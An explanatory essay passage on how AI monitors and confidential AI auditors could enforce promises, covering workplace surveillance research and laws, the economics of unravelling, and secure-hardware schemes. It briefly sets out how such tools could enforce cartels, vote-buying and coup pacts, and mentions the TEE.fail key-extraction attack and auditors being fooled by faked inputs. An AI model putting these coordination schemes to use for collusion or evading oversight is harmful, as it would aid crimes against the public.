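Diplomats use ambiguity to get rivals to sign agreements they would otherwise reject. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained there was only one China. It said it did not challenge that position, but did not say it agreed. China and the United States could each describe this wording as consistent with their own policy, and they went on to build a relationship without settling who should govern Taiwan.

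Ambiguity both helped and harmed the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, took this to mean the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to give up its weapons. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, could say it had promised only to try. A clear deadline with a penalty might have prevented the agreement. But the IRA missed the deadline, and the dispute over its weapons helped bring down the new power-sharing government more than once.

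In December 2004, a deal to restore Northern Ireland's government collapsed after the largest unionist party demanded photographs of the IRA's weapons being destroyed. The IRA refused because it saw the photographs as a humiliation. In September 2005, an international commission reported that the IRA had disarmed, and a Protestant minister and a Catholic priest who had watched the process confirmed it. Power-sharing resumed in 2007, though no photographs had been published. The clergymen's testimony was weaker evidence than a video would have been, but the IRA was willing to accept them as witnesses.

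An AI monitor could have counted the rifles, but it couldn't have settled whether Sinn Féin had promised to deliver them or only to try. If the parties had asked an AI model to interpret the wording before they signed, one side would have learned that its reading would lose. Negotiators who rely on ambiguity may therefore want to agree on which facts a monitor will check and leave the interpretation to later talks. Delay works best when the disputed question is likely to get easier with time. If the stakes are rising, as with a state that could secretly arm, a vague promise may only postpone the conflict until it is more dangerous.

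### The case against perfect enforcement

Even when the terms are clear, people often choose to overlook a breach, which helps relationships survive accidents. Suppose two neighbouring firms share a loading bay, and each blocks it for a day whenever the other does. If one blocks it by mistake, they will keep retaliating in turn. If each instead lets a third of such incidents pass, a single mistake will lead to only two retaliations on average. A program that penalised every breach would remove this leniency.

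The firms could program the software to be lenient, but people adjust to leniency once they can predict it. If a contract openly allows three late deliveries a year, a supplier may treat them as three free ones, much as the parents did once they knew the price of being late. Random leniency avoids this because nobody can count on it. Alternatively, the software could report each breach to a person who decides how to respond. That person can consider reasons the contract doesn't cover, such as a death in the supplier's family, but can also favour friends.

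The argument is stronger for laws than for contracts, because perfect enforcement of a bad law can keep people from seeing the evidence that would have led them to repeal it. In 2013, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued that some American states could legalise marijuana and same-sex marriage only because people had been able to break earlier laws. If the police had caught everyone who smoked marijuana or had a same-sex relationship, voters would have had little chance to learn that the conduct was less harmful than they had feared.

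Ulysses S. Grant took the opposite view when he became president in 1869, saying that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. When the police enforce a law only occasionally, most people can ignore it, and the few they punish are often those with the least influence. If cameras caught every driver who went slightly too fast, voters might soon demand higher speed limits. Grant's argument works for laws that most people break, but strict enforcement does little to help a small minority whose conduct the majority dislikes, which is the group Marlinspike had in mind.

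Strict enforcement is less of a threat with contracts than with laws, because the parties chose the terms, at least in principle, and can usually change them by agreement. But millions of people sign employment contracts and leases that they had no part in writing. If a standard lease bans overnight guests and a smart lock detects every visitor, a rule that tenants could once safely ignore starts to restrict how they live.

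## What do the people being watched lose, and can promises be checked without exposing them?

A tenant whose smart lock records every visitor loses some privacy even if the landlord never enforces a rule about guests. The landlord could also use the records to decide whose rent to raise, or sell them to a company that screens tenants. The tenant may worry about both. Loss of privacy, stress, weaker bargaining power and later uses of the data are separate harms, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

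### What employers collect

In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report on the devices and software that employers use to monitor workers, nicknamed "bossware". It names dozens of products and draws on the experience of 25 workers in industries such as healthcare, warehousing and software (Lansing, 2026, *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). The products include GPS trackers, cameras, microphones and wearable devices. Some record workers' fingerprints, eye movements or how they walk, and some keep tracking them after work.

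Twenty-five accounts can show that these practices exist but not how common they are. Members of the coalition also campaign for tighter rules. Still, much of this data has little to do with any promise a worker might make. An employer checking whether a driver used a phone at the wheel doesn't need to know where he went on Sunday.

### Does monitoring cause stress?

Californian workers under AI surveillance report more stress, more pressure to meet quotas and more fear of discipline, according to the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *AI Workplace Surveillance*. But warehouses that monitor closely may also set harsh quotas, so we can't tell from such reports how much of the stress comes from the monitoring.

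Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better estimate of the average effect of electronic monitoring. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01, or practically zero, with performance. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people, and also found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence of better performance.

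A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half of its workers, a monitored worker picked at random would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if monitoring had no effect. A minority of workers could still suffer badly even if the average effect is small. Most of the studies also predate AI that can interpret every minute of a recording.

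The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* says that poor mental health is strongly linked to non-stop tracking, and recommends collecting data only when the work or the law requires it. Recording less often may not reduce stress much, though, because Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring raised stress whatever form it took. They did find that workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive.

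The lack of any average effect on performance is some evidence against the idea that monitors make new promises possible. But in Nairobi, minibus owners used their trackers to change what they asked of their drivers. A monitor probably has much less effect if the employer installs it without changing the agreement.

### How records weaken a worker's bargaining position

Better evidence of effort can cut a worker's rent, as in the earlier bonus examples. Data that isn't about her work can also cost her money. Lansing describes "surveillance wages", where an employer uses predictive software to estimate the lowest pay a worker would accept.

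Suppose a job is worth $30 an hour to an employer. Half the applicants would accept $15 and the other half would insist on $20, but the employer can't tell which are which. Offering $20 attracts everyone and leaves a profit of $10 an hour. Offering $15 leaves a profit of $15 but attracts only half of them, for an average of $7.50 per applicant. The employer therefore offers $20, and people who would have accepted $15 get an extra $5. If software can identify them, the employer offers them $15 and keeps the other $5, without anybody working differently.

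The software could also create jobs. If the job were worth only $22 to the employer, the employer would do best to offer everyone $15, and applicants who needed $20 would turn it down. If software identified those applicants, the employer would hire them at $20, the least they would accept.

Complete records also give an employer more reasons to punish people. *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can flag infractions a human manager would have missed and add up minor ones automatically. Suppose a worker does 100 small tasks a day and breaks some trivial rule in 1 percent of them. Over a year of 230 working days, the software would record 230 infractions. If she starts organising a union, her employer can fire her for any of them. The report, published by NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, lists the suppression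 of collective action among the harms of these systems. An accurate monitor makes this easier, because the worker can no longer say that her employer made up the infraction.

### Why consent may protect little

Monitoring only people who agree to it may not protect those who feel unable to refuse. In 2024, Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The regulator thought that few of them would have felt able to refuse their employer, and that Serco could have used ID cards or fobs instead.

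Consent can fail even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose five carers do work worth $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30 an hour. Agencies can't tell them apart, so competition leads them to pay every carer the average, $20. Then a monitor that can prove what a carer's work is worth becomes available, and each carer may choose whether to wear it.

The two best carers volunteer for monitoring because they can now earn more than $20. The other three are worth $15 on average, so agencies cut the pay of anyone without a monitor to $15. The $20 carer then volunteers too. That leaves two carers worth $12.50 on average, so the $15 carer volunteers, and agencies can work out what the last carer is worth without monitoring her. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

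Now suppose that each carer dislikes the monitor as much as losing $3 an hour. The process then stops before it reaches the $15 carer, who would have only $12 left after volunteering:

| Value of her work | Pay before the monitor | Does she volunteer? | Pay afterwards, less $3 if monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | No | $12.50 |
| $15 | $20 | No | $12.50 |
| $20 | $20 | Yes | $17 |
| $25 | $20 | Yes | $22 |
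| $30 | $20 | Yes | $27 |
| Total | $100 | | $91 |

Everyone who wears the monitor has agreed to it, yet three of the five carers are worse off and the group has lost $9 an hour. The $20 carer gains nothing from proving her worth, but she agrees to wear the monitor because she would earn only $15 if she refused. The example leaves out any benefit from better care. If the monitor also made carers more patient, or helped agencies send the best ones to the hardest cases, the gains could exceed the $9.

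In practice, unravelling often stops early. Some people dislike monitoring too much to join, as the low take-up of tracking devices in American car insurance showed. People also tend to be too unsuspicious of silence. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players often withheld unfavourable information, and that other players underestimated how unfavourable it was. This protection may not last. Players became more suspicious when they repeatedly saw how their guesses had turned out, and an employer with thousands of applicants gets such feedback constantly. Refusing to be monitored is also weaker evidence of having something to hide if many people have an innocent reason to refuse, such as not owning a suitable phone.

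The law can prevent unravelling, but a ban on asking for information may not be enough. Several American states forbid employers to ask applicants about their past pay. In a survey by Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020), 25 percent of workers said they would disclose it whether or not an employer asked, and others were more likely to disclose it if they thought rival candidates had. To protect the people who stay silent, a law has to stop employers from using what others volunteer.

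### When driving data changes hands

People who agree to be monitored for one purpose may have their data used for another. General Motors (GM) presented its Smart Driver feature as a way for drivers to assess their own driving. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had enrolled people through a misleading sign-up process, recorded some cars' locations as often as every three seconds, and sold location and driving data without adequate consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose files insurers used to set prices and deny coverage.

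Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet near Seattle, told *The New York Times* that his insurance had gone up 21 percent. The file he requested from the data broker LexisNexis listed 640 trips by him and his wife, along with any hard braking or speeding.

Driving data reused without drivers' knowledge may make prices fairer, since careful drivers pay less, but it can't make anyone drive more carefully. Safer driving produced about two thirds of the gains in the insurance programme where drivers chose to be monitored, so hidden reuse loses the larger benefit. It may also make people refuse later offers of monitoring that would have benefited them.

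The FTC's final order, issued in January 2026, bars GM from giving this kind of data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent for most data collection from their cars.

Workplace monitoring software also leaks data. Researchers recorded 121 instances in which nine platforms sent workers' data to outside companies, including Meta, according to Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026). The count doesn't show what those companies did with the data. Seth Frotman of the Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice says workplaces have been "unfairly shielded" from basic consumer protection law, in a comment on a page about the research from Northeastern University.

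An employer's promise to delete the worker's recordings is as hard to enforce as her promise to be patient. A contract could forbid reuse, but she would rarely be able to prove a breach, because she can't see what her employer does with its copy of a file. If an insurer later charges her more, she may never learn why.

### Which conduct does the law keep out of contracts?

A legislature can ban a kind of evidence altogether instead of relying on such promises. The ban deliberately keeps some conduct non-contractible, even if a machine could measure it.

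Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or posture, but not from the wording of an email. The Act also distinguishes an emotion from its outward signs, so an agency could have software report that a carer raised her voice on eleven mornings, as long as the software didn't infer that she was angry. Lawyers could argue about whether "impatient" describes an emotion or a way of behaving. A family that employs a carer directly may fall outside the ban, since the Act exempts purely personal use by individuals.

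California's governor signed several workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). One of them, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI monitoring tools to infer emotional states or collect data from the nervous system. The ban isn't limited to biometric data (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026), so it seems to cover a model that looks for anger in emails. Earlier drafts would also have banned drawing inferences from the way people walk and inferring whether they were exercising their legal rights at work.

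AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026). The firm notes that the maximum penalty of $500 per violation is modest but could add up if the state counts each employee or each use as a separate violation. One violation for each of 200 employees would cost up to $100,000. A single $500 penalty might deter a large company no more than the day-care fine deterred late parents.

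SB 947 lets employers measure conduct but restricts what they can do with the result. From 1 July 2027, they may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its result. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets that person use the same data the system used, so the check may not be independent. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it. In a lawsuit, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

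The human check applies to discipline and dismissal and doesn't mention bonuses. So a Californian agency could probably pay a carer extra for each good report from a monitor, but it couldn't fire her on a bad report alone. A lawyer might still argue that withholding an expected bonus is discipline. The legislature also changed "worker" in an earlier draft to "employee" and dropped "deactivation", the term delivery and ride-hailing apps use for removing a worker. These changes may exclude many of the people whom software manages most closely.

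A third Californian law, AB 1331, bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws* (2026) reports that Amazon warehouse workers have complained about employers timing their bathroom breaks. But the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), still lets employers check a worker's entry and exit, so it may not stop employers from timing breaks.

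In July 2026, the British government asked for views on three options for regulating workplace monitoring: guidance, a statutory code, or a duty to consult unions or elected staff representatives before introducing monitoring (Pinsent Masons, *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*). An employer that ignored this duty might have to pay compensation, known as a protective award, according to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The government had no preferred option and was still considering its approach on 3 December, according to Hodge's *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (2026).

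| Law | What employers may not do | What they can still reward or punish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since February 2025 | Use AI to infer emotions from biometric data | Words, timings and a raised voice |
| California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | Use AI monitoring to infer emotional states | Words, timings and what a person hears in a recording |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Fire or discipline on an automated finding alone | Conduct that a person has corroborated |
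| California's AB 1331 | Monitor people in workplace bathrooms | Conduct elsewhere |
| British proposals | Nothing new so far | Whatever existing data protection and employment law allow |

KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes a Burger King headset that checks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". The headset would probably comply with the bans on emotion recognition if that was all it checked, but it could break them if it judged from a cashier's voice whether she was cheerful. The bans therefore push employers towards the measures that are easiest to game.

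Under the European and Californian bans on emotion recognition, carers can still prove they were patient, because a person can listen to a random sample of recordings and judge them. But this makes proof more expensive, which rules out some agreements that both sides might have wanted. In return, neither ban makes an exception for workers who agree to be monitored this way, so no carer has to volunteer just because the others have.

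SB 947 allows a waiver, but only through a union contract that also covers pay and conditions and protects workers from management by algorithm. This is another way to deal with unravelling, because a union decides for all its members at once and none of them looks suspicious for refusing. The British duty to consult would offer weaker protection, since an employer could listen to staff objections and then install the monitor anyway.

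### Can an auditor read the records and forget them?

A technical alternative is to let a machine see the private records and tell people only what they need to know. Forethought sketches an AI auditor that would work like this:

1. The side with the confidential records and the side that wants assurance hire the auditor together and agree on the questions it will answer.
2. The auditor reads the records and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
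3. It works out which answers the evidence supports, investigating further where it needs to.
4. It gives both sides a report with its answers, which also states how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it.
5. The operator deletes the records from the auditor's servers.

A clothing supplier could use this to convince a retailer that no factory in its supply chain used forced labour, without revealing which factories it buys from. Forethought also suggests early uses in financial audits and lawsuits, where an auditor could check whether the documents one side withheld were privileged.

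The design protects whoever holds the records, and the agency would normally hold the records about the carer. To protect her, the microphone would have to send encrypted recordings straight to the auditor, so that the agency never had a copy. The agency might then learn that she had shouted on two mornings in a month, but not what she had said to her sister on the phone.

Deleting the recordings also creates a problem if she disputes the finding, because they may be the only evidence in her favour. SB 947 would require a person to corroborate a finding before the agency could fire her for it, which would be hard without them. The auditor could keep the recordings of the two mornings until her time to appeal ran out and delete the rest immediately.

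Confidentiality doesn't prevent the other losses. A carer may feel just as tense with a machine listening, and the agency could still use the report to bargain down her pay. Confidentiality could even speed up unravelling. If it cut each carer's dislike of monitoring from $3 to $1 an hour in the earlier example, the $15 carer would volunteer too. The $10 carer would then be the only one unmonitored, which would reveal her quality as well. The total loss would fall from $9 to $4 an hour, but nobody's quality would be private any more.

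### Can hardware replace trust in the operator?

In the simple version of Forethought's design, both sides have to trust the operator to run the agreed model and delete the data. Secure hardware is meant to remove the need for that trust. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how such hardware could support a deal.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling ideas. An inventor can't sell an idea without explaining it, but once she has explained it, the buyer can use it without paying. So she keeps quiet, and a useful invention may never be developed. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement helps only if she can later prove that the buyer took the idea from her.

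The proposed solution uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. When the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a secret key. Before sending the program anything, each side can check that the fingerprint matches the code they agreed on, a process called *remote attestation*. An AI agent for the inventor and another for the buyer then bargain inside the protected area. If they reach a deal, the program releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything, so the buyer learns nothing.

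Suppose the idea is worth 100 to the buyer and the inventor could earn 20 from it elsewhere. The deal creates a gain of 80, so if they split it equally, the price is 60. AI agents make mistakes, so the buyer might set a maximum of 70 and the inventor a minimum of 50. If an agent then makes a mistake, the buyer still pays no more than 70 and the inventor still gets at least 50. The paper shows that such limits preserve most of the benefit in its model, and that if an idea is worth more than the hardware can safely protect, revealing part of it can be better than revealing nothing.

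The same method could check a promise. The program would hold the carer's recordings and an AI model, release the agreed answers, and erase everything else. The carer could verify beforehand that the program had no function for sending the recordings to her employer.

Parts of this already work. Chip makers sell processors with protected areas, including some that can run large AI models. Since 2024, Apple has handled some AI requests from its phones on servers designed to delete each person's data after answering, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software. *NDAI Agreements* presents a theoretical model and doesn't test its scheme on real inventors and buyers.

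The weakest part is protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an operator could make a machine appear to be running the agreed program when it wasn't, which the hardware was supposed to prevent. The parties could keep the machine in a building that neither controls, but they would then have to trust whoever runs the building.

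Attestation also can't prove that the model judges fairly or that the records are genuine. Forethought thinks the most useful versions of its auditor would need to be very reliable, and suggests that developers start by building a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or fake. Nobody has yet shown that an AI auditor can reliably tell the difference when a capable opponent controls what it sees. For now, confidential auditing suits parties who want to protect their secrets but have little reason to fake their records, and it is much harder to apply to states that are hiding military secrets.

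### Agreements that harm outsiders

Some promises are unenforceable because the rest of society would suffer if people could rely on them. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals work together and small groups plot coups.

Price-fixing cartels often fail because each member is tempted to undercut the others secretly, and no court will enforce their agreement. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a month while both keep prices high, and a firm that secretly undercuts the other earns 16. If the other firm takes six months to find out, the cheat gains an extra 36. Now suppose each firm puts 20 in escrow, and an AI auditor reads both firms' invoices every month and releases a cheat's deposit to the other firm. Neither firm has to show the other its customer list. A firm that cheated would gain only 6 before losing its deposit of 20, so both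 keep their prices high.

Cartels have already hired people to do this work. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, served a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber. It collected the members' sales figures, worked out which of them had broken the agreed quotas and kept the incriminating documents in its safe in Zurich. The cartel lasted from 1971 to 1999. One of its members reported it to the European Commission in 2000, and in 2003 the Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000. An AI auditor would make such a service cheaper and would leave no store of documents for investigators to find. A member could still confess, but would have fewer documents to support its account.

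Corrupt bargains have a similar weakness. The secret ballot discourages people from selling their votes by making it hard for them to prove how they voted, and Italy banned camera phones from voting booths in 2008 so that voters couldn't photograph their ballots as proof. In 2018, Philip Daian and colleagues described how a program running on secure hardware could enforce vote-buying deals in organisations that vote online by blockchain. It would pay members for voting as the buyer wanted and conceal who had taken part. A team that included one of Daian's co-authors later built a working prototype. A paper vote in a curtained booth is much harder to buy this way, because the program can't monitor how it is cast.

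A coup is harder to organise than a cartel because an officer who approaches the wrong colleague may be arrested. A confidential program could let officers commit to joining only if enough others did, and reveal no names until then. Escrow wouldn't do much to enforce that commitment, since losing a deposit won't worry someone who risks execution. The government could also have loyal officers sign up and learn the names when they are revealed. The same method has good uses, such as holding a complaint of sexual assault until somebody else accuses the same person.

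Forethought thinks the benefits justify developing some versions of these tools, though it regards the balance as an open question. It argues that somebody will probably build them anyway, and that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist cartels and plots. The second argument is doubtful for cartels, because each customer loses too little to put much effort into resisting, while a few firms have much to gain.

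Operators could refuse to audit illegal agreements, but they would have to know what the parties had agreed, and a cartel could run its own copy of the software. Operators could also keep an encrypted copy of the records for a court to open with a warrant. That would help investigators catch a cartel, but operators would also be storing the carer's private conversations, which the auditor was supposed to delete.
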